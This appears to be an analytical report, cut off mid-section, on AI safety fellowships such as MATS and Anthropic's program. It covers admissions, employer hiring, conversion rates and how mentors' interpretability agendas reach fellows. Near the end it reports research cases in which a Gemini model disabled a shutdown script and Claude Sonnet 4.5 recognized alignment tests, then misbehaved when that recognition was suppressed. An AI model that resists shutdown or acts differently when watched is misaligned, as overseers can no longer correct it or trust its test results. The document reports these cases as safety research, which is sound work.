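Comparing applicants just above and just below an admissions cutoff is difficult for MATS because no single score determines who gets in. Most applicants just above the summer 2026 cutoff for advancing to the streams received no offer, so the comparison would mostly be between two groups of rejected applicants.

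The 63 people on that summer's waiting list would be a better comparison group. Mentors had considered them good enough to rank, so they were probably similar to the weaker applicants among the 126 who received offers. But mentors had ranked the strongest applicants higher, so comparing the whole waiting list with everyone who received an offer would make MATS look more effective than it is.

Small sample sizes are another problem. If 60% of applicants without offers were working in AI safety 18 months later, a study with groups of 63 and 126 would have about an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 80% among those with offers. It would often miss a smaller effect, and restricting it to the most similar applicants would make the groups smaller. Thomas-Walters recommends combining data from several programs, but MATS could also combine several of its own cohorts.

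Many applicants who don't get into MATS will join another fellowship. If they do just as well there, the study would show no effect from MATS, even if neither group would have entered the field without some program. The comparison would show what MATS adds to the other options, which is useful for a funder choosing between programs, but not what all the programs achieve together. It would also show little about the strongest fellows, who are far above the cutoff. If the main benefit of MATS is that people enter the field sooner, the study should measure how long they take to get their first job, because both groups might look the same after 18 months.

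A lottery among good applicants would give clearer results. In the comments on the audit, Kidd replied that this could be informative but probably wouldn't be a high priority, since powerful AI may be only a few years away and choosing slightly worse fellows could do serious harm. This objection is stronger against a lottery for every place than against one for the last few. If MATS can barely tell certain applicants apart, choosing between them at random would do little harm, though mentors would have to agree to it. A study of past applicants would avoid the risk of choosing worse fellows.

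Even a good comparison would show only whether a program changed fellows' careers, not whether it helped employers. If a fellow gets a job that would otherwise have gone to someone equally good, the employer has gained nothing. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to ask employers whom else they would have hired. Thomas-Walters found only one organization that had come close to doing this. 80,000 Hours reported 15 cases in which it had helped an organization hire someone whom the organization wasn't otherwise considering.

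## What employers say they hire for, and how many fellows they keep

In early 2024 and again in late 2025, MATS interviewed people who hire AI safety researchers. Their answers help explain why so many newcomers do a fellowship before they get a job, and why a mentor's opinion can matter more to an employer than a published paper. Anthropic has published several figures for how many of its fellows it hires.

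### The two interview studies

The first study is *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues at MATS. They interviewed 31 people for 30 minutes to two hours each in the winter and spring of 2024. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution, which MATS sponsors, that the interviewees were the most senior safety people MATS could reach at every organization that was hiring. But yams and colleagues also list funders, social scientists and policy experts among the interviewees, so some of the 31 were probably not employers.

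For the second study, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Most interviews were about technical research, and some were about governance.

Both studies summarize interviews. The 2024 study condenses the views of anonymous interviewees into a consensus, so readers can't see who disagreed. MATS describes the 2025 findings as impressions from interviews, and Teichman did all the interviewing and analysis. MATS chose whom to interview, and it benefits if employers appear to need its fellows. It asks for donations at the end of the 2025 report. Still, some of the answers are unflattering to MATS, such as the complaint that three-month fellowships are often too short, which suggests that it didn't simply pick the answers it liked.

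### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

In 2024, MATS sorted researchers into three types:

- Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda and use each result to choose the next experiment. MATS's examples include Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda.
- Connectors create new agendas, usually by turning a theoretical argument about AI risk into something that people can test. One example is Buck Shlegeris, known for work on AI control.
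- Amplifiers help other people's research along by managing people and projects. They need enough technical knowledge to follow the work. Many of MATS's own research managers fit this description.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model hides its mistakes. A Connector might think of a new way to define and detect hiding, an Iterator would run twenty versions of a test, and an Amplifier would notice that two colleagues were duplicating each other's work. Many researchers do some of each, and the types become harder to tell apart as people gain experience.

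The interviewees' preferences in 2024 differed somewhat by type of organization:

| Type of organization | Whom it most wanted |
|---|---|
| Large AI companies | Experienced Iterators with a strong background in machine learning |
| Safety organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators with some experience |
| Safety organizations with about 10 to 30 staff | Iterators and Amplifiers |
| Universities | Iterators, with more interest in Connectors than elsewhere |
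| Funders of independent researchers | People with proposals in a few established research directions |

Large companies had more experiments waiting than their staff could run. Small organizations had usually formed around one Connector's idea and needed people to pursue it, so a second Connector with a different idea was less useful. One interviewee, asked about hiring another person with big ideas, said the ideas "would have to be really good". Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that almost nobody hires Connectors, partly because the good ones are already well known and often lead their own organizations.

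Many applicants to MATS and similar programs wanted to be Connectors. Yams and colleagues concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced Connectors for the jobs and funding available.

Employers mostly hire for work they already plan to do, so the field could be short of new research agendas without the shortage appearing in job postings. In its 2025 report, MATS suggested that training people to set research agendas may be more valuable than training more people to work on existing ones.

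### Why employers rely on references

In the 2025 interviews, a major problem for technical organizations was a shortage of senior people who could supervise new staff, even where there was money to hire. In the 2024 interviews, the shortage of research leaders was mainly at mid-sized organizations. The problem may have spread, or MATS may have spoken to different kinds of employers.

The shortage affects hiring because a senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of people well. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling in size each year, and Kidd believed one person there had managed 18 people. A new employee who needs a lot of help leaves their manager less time for everyone else, so a bad hire does much more harm than wasting a salary. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision.

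Employers can't easily judge from a résumé how much supervision a candidate needs. They can't tell from a paper with five authors who chose the question or how often the first author got stuck, and an interview is too short to find out. Someone who has worked with the candidate for months will often know. According to MATS, employers therefore trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague with an established reputation, more than credentials, interviews or publications.

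A recommendation is most useful when the employer knows how generous the recommender usually is. One complaint in the interviews was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". A team can better judge a mentor's praise if the mentor has recommended several fellows to it and called only one of them exceptional.

A fellowship can provide both kinds of evidence. Anthropic's fellows spend months working with people from the company that might hire them. MATS fellows often leave with a reference from a researcher other employers know.

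Anthropic and OpenAI also ask fellowship applicants for references, so a newcomer who knows nobody in the field may have the same difficulty getting a fellowship as getting a job.

Besides scarce supervision, internal limits on staff numbers can prevent hiring. Some larger organizations told MATS that they had the capacity to take on more people but couldn't because of these limits, so a better reference would not help an applicant there.

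References also seem less central in Google DeepMind's published hiring process. According to *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026), the company's AGI Safety and Alignment Team first reads each applicant's résumé and a short note about why they want the job and would be good at it. Those who pass have a short screening interview, then about four longer interviews, and finally interviews with particular teams. Farquhar and Shah don't mention references. Applicants don't need a recommendation to be considered, though a familiar mentor's name on a résumé might still help.

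Other employers also seem to value training programs. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on a 2025 survey by 80,000 Hours of 38 leaders of organizations working on advanced AI. When asked how people could prepare for a job, several respondents named the same few programs. This fits MATS's account, although employers could favor a program because it teaches useful skills, because it provides references, or both.

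### How references give mentors influence

Because references matter so much, mentors have considerable influence over fellows' careers. At MATS, the same mentor may choose a fellow, propose the project, endorse the fellow's application for an extension and give employers a reference. A fellow who comes to think the project is unimportant might hesitate to say so, for fear of a weaker reference.

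Fellows may keep doubts to themselves even if their mentors don't intend it. Some mentors may welcome disagreement and give a better reference to a fellow who argues well. In these studies, MATS interviewed employers, so the results can't show how often fellows withhold doubts.

Employers suggested that every fellow should leave with a standardized evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would make fellows easier to compare and might help those whose mentors write dull letters, but it would also give more weight to one person's judgment. The evaluations might also be less informative than they appear, since MATS mentors already rate fellows on four qualities and their scores largely reflect a single general impression.

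Research taste would be especially hard to rate fairly. MATS calls it perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop, but nobody can check a fellow's choice of question against a correct answer at the end of a program. A mentor would have to rely on their own taste, and might give higher scores to fellows who choose the questions the mentor would have chosen.

### How long it takes to judge a researcher

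Employers told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. Two fellows might finish with equally good papers, even if one needed the mentor's help every week and the other would have managed alone. The difference may become clear only when a project fails and the fellow has to decide what to do next. A six- or twelve-month extension gives the mentor more chances to see how the fellow handles that.

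Some employers also suggested shorter, four-week placements designed purely for hiring, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates but produce less research. The two requests are compatible, because four weeks may be enough to find out whether someone works well in a particular team, while judging independence takes longer.

A short program also has little time to make someone a better researcher. Yams and colleagues wrote that the necessary skills usually take years to develop, so MATS depends heavily on finding people who are already about 90% of the way there. If they are right, much of a fellowship's value to employers is that it shows them which fellows are good researchers.

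### What employers expect as AI does more of the research

Iterators were still in the greatest demand in late 2025, but a majority of the technical organizations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. They reasoned that AI would do more of the daily coding and running of experiments, so the ability to think of new research directions would matter more. Employers also expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years.

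This was a change from 2024, when interviewees' predictions about future hiring had pointed in no consistent direction.

AI tools were already affecting which engineers employers preferred. According to the 2025 interviews, senior engineers benefited much more from the tools because they noticed and corrected badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted such code, and someone had to rewrite it later. By July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety team allowed coding agents in all its engineering interviews. Farquhar and Shah warned that most candidates who did not use the agents would probably fail.

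Kidd made a different prediction around New Year 2026, telling The Cognitive Revolution that Amplifiers would probably be the most sought-after type within a year or two. In both predictions, AI reduces the technical skill that research requires, but Kidd expected this to leave a shortage of good managers rather than good ideas.

When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked. Its impression was that the three types were still useful, but that AI companies increasingly wanted a mixture of Iterator and Connector, or at least Iterators with extremely good research taste.

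Fellowships may not be the best preparation for this change. When a mentor proposes the project, the fellow gets more practice at carrying out an idea than at finding one. Yams and colleagues thought Connectors develop slowly, through wide reading and regular debate with other researchers, and may produce little for a long time. That is hard to fit into a program that expects a paper or poster after a few months. Still, Kidd named Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and, to some extent, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research as Connectors who came through MATS.

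### Why companies fill safety engineering jobs from inside

Some safety jobs at frontier labs involve little research. Researchers look for new ways to make models safer, and implementation engineers build the successful methods into the labs' products.

When researchers develop a training method that stops a model from helping people make chemical weapons, engineers have to add it to the model's training without making the model refuse ordinary chemistry homework, write worse code or get more facts wrong. According to MATS, nobody can learn this work outside a frontier lab, and it requires software skills that people usually develop over years in industry.

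Companies therefore fill most of these jobs with engineers they already employ, who know their systems and standards. Fellows are at a disadvantage because they mostly work with public tools and can finish a fellowship without seeing the company's production code. They have a better chance of getting a research job, particularly if they specialize in something the company needs, such as evaluating language models.

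Research jobs at large AI companies require strong software skills too. The 2024 interviewees warned that many developers would struggle in codebases as large as those at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Employers suggested that programs prepare fellows by having them work in a large shared codebase and submit changes for review, as they would at a company.

A company can therefore expand its safety work considerably without hiring many fellows, if most of the new jobs are in implementation.

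### How many fellows Anthropic hires

Anthropic has published three conversion figures, which differ in whom they cover and what they count. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Expands AI Fellowship* (2025) reported the first from the company's post on X. The second comes from Anthropic's posting for the May and July 2026 safety cohorts, and the third from its current program page.

| When Anthropic gave the figure | Share of fellows | Which fellows | What happened |
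|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 40% | First cohort | Joined Anthropic full time |
| By January 2026 | Over 40% | "Previous cohorts" | Received a full-time offer |
| By October 2026 | Over 35% | "Past cohorts" | Joined Anthropic to work full time on AI safety |

The first two figures probably describe mostly the same people. The January posting's figure for published papers also closely matches the one for the first cohort alone, although the posting refers to "cohorts" in the plural.

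If that cohort had the 10 to 15 people Anthropic planned for, 40% is about four to six people, and each fellow accounts for 7 to 10 percentage points. The share who received offers could be slightly higher than the share who joined because one person declined, or the two figures could describe the same people.

The newest rate, over 35%, covers a much larger group. More than 200 people have participated so far, but some were probably still in the program when Anthropic calculated the rate. It would mean more than 35 hires if 100 participants had finished, or more than 52 if 150 had.

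The fall from 40% to 35% doesn't necessarily mean that later fellows did worse. The first cohort was so small that one more or one fewer hire would have changed its rate by more than five percentage points. It also has little effect on the newer average. If 53 of 150 fellows had joined, including 6 of the first 15, the rate for everyone after the first cohort would be 47 out of 135, also about 35%.

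Anthropic therefore seems to have hired a similar share of its fellows while making the program much larger. That was possible partly because its safety teams were growing quickly. If the teams stopped growing, that share could fall even if the fellows were just as good.

Most applicants are rejected before they can be considered for a job this way. Kidd recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that the Anthropic program accepted about 2% of applicants. At that rate, if 35% of fellows were then hired, 1,000 applicants would produce 20 fellows and 7 hires. Anthropic's fellows have good prospects partly because the company has already turned down nearly all applicants.

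### How many of Anthropic's new hires come from fellowships

Recruitment was an explicit purpose of Anthropic's fellows program. In a 2025 job posting for someone to lead it, Anthropic wrote that this and similar programs had recently "led to a majority of our research papers and new hires" on the Alignment Science team. The job also included helping to place successful fellows in full-time jobs at Anthropic and other safety organizations.

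This share of new hires can be very different from a conversion rate. If a team hires ten people and six of them come from a fellowship with 100 participants, the fellowship supplied 60% of the hires, but its conversion rate is only 6%.

The statement is the best direct evidence that mentorship programs have become a main route onto a frontier lab's alignment team. But it covers only one team over an unspecified number of "recent months", and Anthropic gives no numbers, including for how many hires came from its own fellowship. Few people had finished that fellowship at the time, so many of the hires may have come from similar programs, probably including MATS.

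Anthropic decides which of these figures to publish, and it uses them to attract applicants. It could make them much more informative by reporting how many people in each cohort started, received an offer and accepted it, and which teams they joined.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI can't yet have a final conversion rate for its safety fellowship, because the first round doesn't end until February 2027.

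OpenAI takes about 30 people a year into its residency in general AI research and makes a full-time offer to nearly everyone who performs well, according to *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025). By July 2025, every resident with an offer had accepted.

Making offers to nearly every resident who performs well doesn't necessarily mean a high conversion rate, because the rate also depends on how many perform well. If 15 of 30 residents did and 14 of them received offers, fewer than half of all residents would have received one. Residents are also a poor comparison for safety fellows because they are employees with full benefits, and many may go on to jobs outside safety.

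Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a conversion rate for the newcomers its safety researchers mentor. Its safety team encourages members to advise outside research projects, partly to help the field grow. Farquhar and Shah write that many of the people they have advised now work full time in safety, some at Google DeepMind and many at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. A conversion rate would leave out those who joined other organizations, even though they also contribute to the team's aim of growing the field.

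## How newcomers reach interpretability teams

Conversion rates measure how many fellows get jobs, but not where their research topics come from. Interpretability is a good field for tracing the origins of those topics because a few mentors have trained many of its newcomers and have written openly about whom they choose, what they advise and when they changed their minds. Evidence from one field can show that a company team's agenda reaches newcomers, but not how common this is across AI safety.

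### Neel Nanda's stream

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, chooses his MATS fellows separately from the rest of the program. He has applicants do some research instead of interviewing them. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, he asked applicants in August 2025 to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They could take another two hours to write a summary. He encouraged them to use language models for code and writing, to see how they would work with the tools researchers use.

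Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant forms a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the results clearly. For example, an applicant who suspects that a model refuses a harmless programming question because the question contains the word "kill" could replace the word and check whether the model answers.

In MATS's *AI Interpretability*, an older page probably from late 2024, Nanda told applicants that he preferred a small, rigorous claim to a bold one that went beyond the evidence. He also listed "shared research taste" as a criterion because he wanted fellows who were excited by the same questions he was. He advised applicants not to tailor their work to this, and mentioned it only to be open about how he chose. So by his own account, some of the agreement between Nanda and his fellows comes from selection.

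After the research task, about 32 applicants enter a paid, five-week online exploration phase. For three weeks they study part time, reading papers and trying projects that last a few days. They then work full time in pairs on a two-week research sprint. Nanda chooses about eight people, largely based on the sprints. Those chosen spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, again working in pairs, and each pair writes a paper. Nanda meets with each pair for an hour and a half a week.

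Applications for Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 cohort closed on December 23, 2025, and the research phase was due to end nearly eight months later, on August 21, 2026 (Ha, 2025, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*). The long process lets Nanda watch people do research before he commits to supervising them. Some of the employers MATS interviewed wanted short placements for the same reason.

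Three quarters of those who enter the exploration phase don't reach the research phase, but many still benefit. In the summer 2025 cohort, five of them found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. His advice therefore affects the work of many more people than the eight he finally selects.

### How fellows choose their problems

Applicants can choose their own problem, but Nanda gives them a long list of suggestions and says he is more excited by work that matches his interests. An applicant may therefore spend 20 hours on one of Nanda's suggestions without joining his stream. By changing the list, he can influence what applicants study before he selects anyone.

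During the research phase, Nanda helps fellows choose a problem, design experiments and decide when to abandon an idea. He describes this as lending them his research taste while they develop their own. He thinks taste takes a long time to learn because researchers rarely find out quickly whether they made a good choice, but an experienced person can apply it in minutes. A weekly meeting can therefore save a fellow from spending a month on an experiment that couldn't have answered the question.

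A fellow who can't yet judge whether a research problem is promising needs a mentor who can. This reliance can also spread the mentor's priorities, because the fellow may not find out for years whether the advice was right.

### Where Nanda's fellows went

In August 2025, Nanda reported that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years. Seven of them (14%) were doing interpretability research at frontier labs, and two led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute. The share at frontier labs could rise, because some of the 50 had only recently worked with him. Nanda doesn't break down the seven by company, so it is unclear how many joined his own team rather than Anthropic or another lab.

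Arthur Conmy worked at Redwood Research, took part in MATS and joined Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, where by August 2025 he led the Applied Interpretability team. He has also mentored MATS fellows. When Google DeepMind was recruiting for the Applied Interpretability team, its ideal candidate had some hands-on experience of interpretability research on language models, which Nanda's fellows get. However, Conmy is a poor example of how the program trains beginners, because Nanda writes that Conmy already had several very good interpretability papers when he became a fellow.

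MATS reports that Joseph Bloom worked with Nanda in its fifth cohort, in winter 2023-24, and is now Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute is a government body that examines the models companies build.

Other mentors' fellows have also reached company teams. Hoagy Cunningham was the lead author of a 2023 interpretability paper, written with the mentor Lee Sharkey, that MATS lists as its fellows' work. Wes Gurnee's paper on finding individual neurons came out of MATS's winter 2022-23 cohort. By March 2025, both were among the Anthropic researchers credited in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025).

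### Anthropic's open-source circuits project

Lindsey and colleagues used a method called circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Researchers first describe the model's internal activity in terms of features, patterns that often correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a place or a grammatical rule. They then estimate how strongly each feature active on a particular prompt affects later features and the model's answer. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of some of the steps between prompt and answer.

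Suppose a model is asked to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph might show that a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which then combines with a feature for capitals to produce "Austin". A researcher can test this explanation by replacing the Texas feature with one for California. If the model then outputs "Sacramento", the explanation was probably right about that step.

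Outside researchers couldn't trace circuits in Haiku, because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, built a version of the method for models whose weights anyone can download. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who had both worked on the Haiku study, mentored them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release on May 29, less than three months after the first fellows started.

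*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the existing tools for finding, viewing and checking circuits as complicated and scattered across several software libraries. The fellows combined these steps in one library. Decode Research, a separate group, added the graphs to its website, Neuronpedia, so people could also make them without writing code. Researchers could produce graphs for their own prompts, label and share them, and change features to see the effect on the answer. The fellows' examples included multi-step reasoning and the handling of several languages in small models from Google and Meta.

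In this case, the method clearly passed from a company's team to its fellows, and then to anyone who used the library. The fellowship seems less likely to have changed what Hanna wanted to study. Hanna's *Google PhD Fellowship* describes work from 2024 on making circuit-finding more accurate, and an earlier kind of library for finding circuits in open models. Anthropic had apparently found someone who already shared its interest and had the right skills.

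The project doesn't show that either fellow got a permanent job through it. The paper lists Hanna's affiliation as the University of Amsterdam and Piotrowski's as Anthropic, but a fellow might list the company without being an employee.

### How Google DeepMind's change of agenda reached fellows

Research on sparse autoencoders is the clearest example of a changing agenda. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to one understandable concept.

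MATS fellows helped start research on sparse autoencoders for interpretability. A 2023 paper by Cunningham, Sharkey and colleagues reported that these produced more interpretable features than other methods did. Google DeepMind's team and newcomers in Nanda's stream then spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* (Caples, Nainani and colleagues, 2025) began as an exploration-phase sprint in the winter 2024-25 cohort and used sparse autoencoders to look for circuits in a larger model.

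In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's team reported disappointing results from research on detecting harmful requests, even when users disguised them with jailbreaks. They compared their standard method, a linear probe, with probes that could use only a few sparse autoencoder features. A linear probe is a simple classifier that can use all of the model's activity at a chosen point. The researchers expected the restricted probes to handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better, because those probes would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

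The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks that weren't in its training data. A probe using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The features did help the team notice formatting differences between its harmful and harmless examples. Fixing those differences may have improved the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on them.

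The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority, though it still considered them useful for exploring unexpected behavior. One experiment wouldn't have persuaded the team, but other researchers had found similar problems. One study it cited, by Kantamneni, the MATS fellow Joshua Engels, Nanda and colleagues, tested sparse autoencoders in four difficult situations, such as having little data or incorrect labels. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that early results often looked promising, but the advantage disappeared whenever the researchers compared the autoencoders with a strong alternative.

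A fellow therefore supplied some of the evidence for the company team's change of direction, just as earlier fellows had helped popularize sparse autoencoders. Fellows and senior researchers influenced each other's ideas, although the senior researchers decided what to recommend to the next group of applicants.

Nanda's advice to applicants changed over about two years:

| When | What Nanda told applicants |
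|---|---|
| Probably late 2024 | Mechanistic interpretability means reverse-engineering the algorithms a model has learned, and a deep understanding is valuable even if it answers only a narrow question. |
| February 2025 | Sparse autoencoders, which dominated earlier rounds, are now less exciting. Models that reason at length before answering are a promising subject. |
| August 2025 | Complete reverse-engineering is unlikely to succeed. Applicants should consider studying models' high-level behavior or using interpretability for practical tasks, and should try simple methods first. |
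| For the January 2027 cohort | Start from what AI safety needs, then use any suitable method, including reading a model's written reasoning. |

The February advice came shortly before the team published its results, so applicants heard about the change early. The change also wasn't sudden, as Nanda dates his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024 in MATS's *Neel Nanda*, the page for his current stream.

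Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains its interpretability team's new approach and urges other researchers to adopt it. Under this approach, a project starts from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe. Researchers then find a task on current models that measures progress toward that goal, and try the simplest methods first. If they want to explore without such a task, they stop after a set period, ideally about two weeks, and check whether they have found anything they can test.

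In an example from the team's own work, a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internal activity.

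Several of the other examples were MATS projects. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang trained a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue. They had to keep the model from learning the cue, and they could not change the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing activity related to the unwanted concept during training. Their success depended on how the trained model behaved, whereas Caples and Nainani had looked for circuits.

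Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin studied how training a model to reason changes it. The original and reasoning models differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. They then had the original model write the text and used the reasoning model to determine when it should reconsider. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, so the original model could already do much of the work but was bad at changing course at the right time.

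The advice and the projects changed in the same direction, which is good evidence that a company team's agenda can reach newcomers within months, but it doesn't prove that the advice caused each project. Fellows could read the same disappointing results as their mentor, and new reasoning models gave everyone new things to study. The team also shared its views outside the program, including in Nanda's (2025) talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Comparing these fellows with interpretability fellows under other mentors in the same months would help separate Nanda's influence from changes in the whole field.

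### Whether the new advice is good for newcomers

The main objection to the pragmatic approach is that important discoveries often come from curiosity, before anyone can say what they will be useful for. One commenter on the team's post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of a theory they hadn't yet invented. The team accepted that it might miss some breakthroughs, and its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven research to support. But the team argued that many researchers already prefer such work and tend to stick too long with ideas that aren't working, so the next researcher should probably be more pragmatic.

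This argument depends on what other researchers are doing. A mentor who steers eight fellows toward practical tasks makes the field more varied if most interpretability researchers follow their curiosity. But if most mentors start giving the same advice, the next eight fellows would add more by exploring.

Company mentors gave differing advice. Lindsey told the Google DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but is wary of focusing on them too early. Christina Lu, a MATS fellow who worked with him, began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The group experimented for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a pattern of internal activity that seemed to represent the character. The group could then test whether strengthening that pattern made the model harder to jailbreak.

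Lindsey's team can explore more freely because it is often among the first to examine the inside of a new frontier model, where there is more left to discover. A fellow working on a small open model that many people have already studied may need a clearer goal.

This freedom can also lead to practical results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it recognized them as tests. To see what would happen, Lindsey's team adjusted the model's internal activity so that it was less likely to treat a test as a test, and it then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Google DeepMind cited this case in support of its own approach, since a simple method had worked despite the researchers' very incomplete understanding of the model.

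### Mentors and fellows who chose other agendas

Lee Sharkey also moved away from sparse autoencoders, but in a different direction from Nanda. According to the older MATS page, from when Sharkey worked at Apollo Research, he was especially interested in projects that used sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. He now works at Goodfire and, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, offers fellows a different way to reverse-engineer a model.

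Sharkey's method, parameter decomposition, splits up a model's weights, which are fixed after training, whereas a sparse autoencoder splits up the model's activity, which changes with every prompt. The aim is to find simple components, only a few of which the model needs for any given input. Each component might then correspond to one part of what the model has learned to do. Sharkey believes this could solve several problems with sparse autoencoders, and considers the method ready for language models.

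Applicants to MATS can find two experienced mentors who reacted to the same problem in nearly opposite ways. Nanda largely gave up on complete reverse-engineering, while Sharkey looked for a better way to do it. This suggests that interpretability mentors don't all teach the same agenda.

Within Sharkey's stream, however, projects should at least draw on ideas from parameter decomposition. He agrees on a direction with fellows instead of assigning one, because he thinks people do better research when the question motivates them. On the older page, he told applicants that proposing their own project would probably neither help nor hurt their chances. He was most excited by people with their own good ideas, but expected most applicants to be worse than he was at thinking of projects that would interest him.

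Jesse Hoogland moved further from his mentor's topic. In Evan Hubinger's MATS stream on deceptive AI, he became interested in how models develop during training. He then helped organize two conferences, including one on alignment and singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. Timaeus's agenda, developmental interpretability, grew out of this work.

Hoogland calls MATS the turning point in his career, though the program doesn't seem to have determined what he studied. Newcomers may find it harder to pursue a subject of their own when few mentors know it. Sharkey, for instance, was open to projects on singular learning theory but warned applicants that they would be risky because he had no expertise in it. MATS now counts Timaeus's research among the long shots it supports, so later fellows have a better chance of finding a mentor for an agenda that didn't exist when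 Hoogland applied.

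## The argument that the programs narrow research taste

Hoogland left his mentor's topic and built a research agenda of his own. Critics of mentorship programs worry that such people are exceptions, and that most fellows learn to value whatever their mentors value. The full argument runs as follows:

1. Mentors decide most of what fellows work on.
2. Many mentors work for the same few employers, so they favor similar questions.
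3. Mentors also choose the fellows and judge their work, and they think better of people who share their taste.
4. Employers hire the fellows whom mentors recommend most highly.
5. Some of those fellows become mentors and choose the next fellows in the same way.
6. The first mentors' preferences therefore guide a growing share of the field's work, whether or not they are right.

There is good evidence that mentors control topics in Anthropic's program and in many MATS streams. Employers told MATS that they trust a known researcher's recommendation more than a publication, though this comes from interviews, not hiring records.

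The claim about shared employers is weaker. Some MATS mentors work at frontier labs, but people at nonprofits and other independent groups lead most of the January 2027 streams for which the mentors' employer is clear. People with the same employer can also disagree about research.

Mentors select for agreement to some extent. Nanda has listed shared research taste among his criteria, and MATS applicants who ranked AI risks the way MATS does were more likely to interest a stream's mentors. Mentors may also judge fellows' work more kindly when they agree with it, but this is conjecture. Former fellows such as Nina Panickssery and Arthur Conmy have become mentors, but the claim that they choose people the way their own mentors did is also conjecture.

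A small hiring bias can let one research approach take over a field only if few fellows abandon their mentors' preferences. Suppose mentors are evenly split between two approaches, and fellows who favor the first are 1.2 times as likely to be hired and become mentors. If every fellow keeps their mentor's preference, 71% of mentors will favor the first approach after five generations, and eventually nearly all will. If a fifth of fellows instead switch from their mentor's approach to the other one during the program, the share levels off at about 61%.

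Newcomers can also come to think alike without mentors' influence. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how the field's ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Many applicants encounter those ideas before they have a mentor.

### Why the best approach shouldn't get everyone

It can be a mistake for most newcomers to end up on one approach, even if it is the best one. The philosopher Philip Kitcher illustrated why in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), where he imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that X-ray images are more likely to reveal it than guessing and building models, so each sensibly chooses X-rays. But only guesswork would have solved this molecule, and because nobody tries it, they never find the structure.

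The mathematics depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each extra person on a method adds less than the one before. As an invented example, suppose 40 researchers can work on approach A or approach B. There is a 60% chance that A can work at all and a 30% chance that B can. If an approach can work, each researcher on it has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding. With n researchers, the chances of success are:

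A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.9^n)

B: 0.3 × (1 − 0.9^n)

With all 40 people on A, the chance of success is 59%. With 25 on A and 15 on B, A's chance falls only to 55.7%, and B has a 23.8% chance. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.443 × 0.762), or 66%. The fortieth person on A adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, while the first person on B adds about 1.2.

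The best split is 26 people on A and 14 on B, which is barely better than 25 and 15. But in a field of 12 people or fewer, everyone should work on A. So concentrating on one approach can make sense for a very small group and become a mistake as the group grows.

Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, yet a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher argued that their persistence was better for geology than if everyone had given up, even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable on the evidence of the time.

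### When dividing the work doesn't help

The result depends on the assumptions, as a few changes to the example show:

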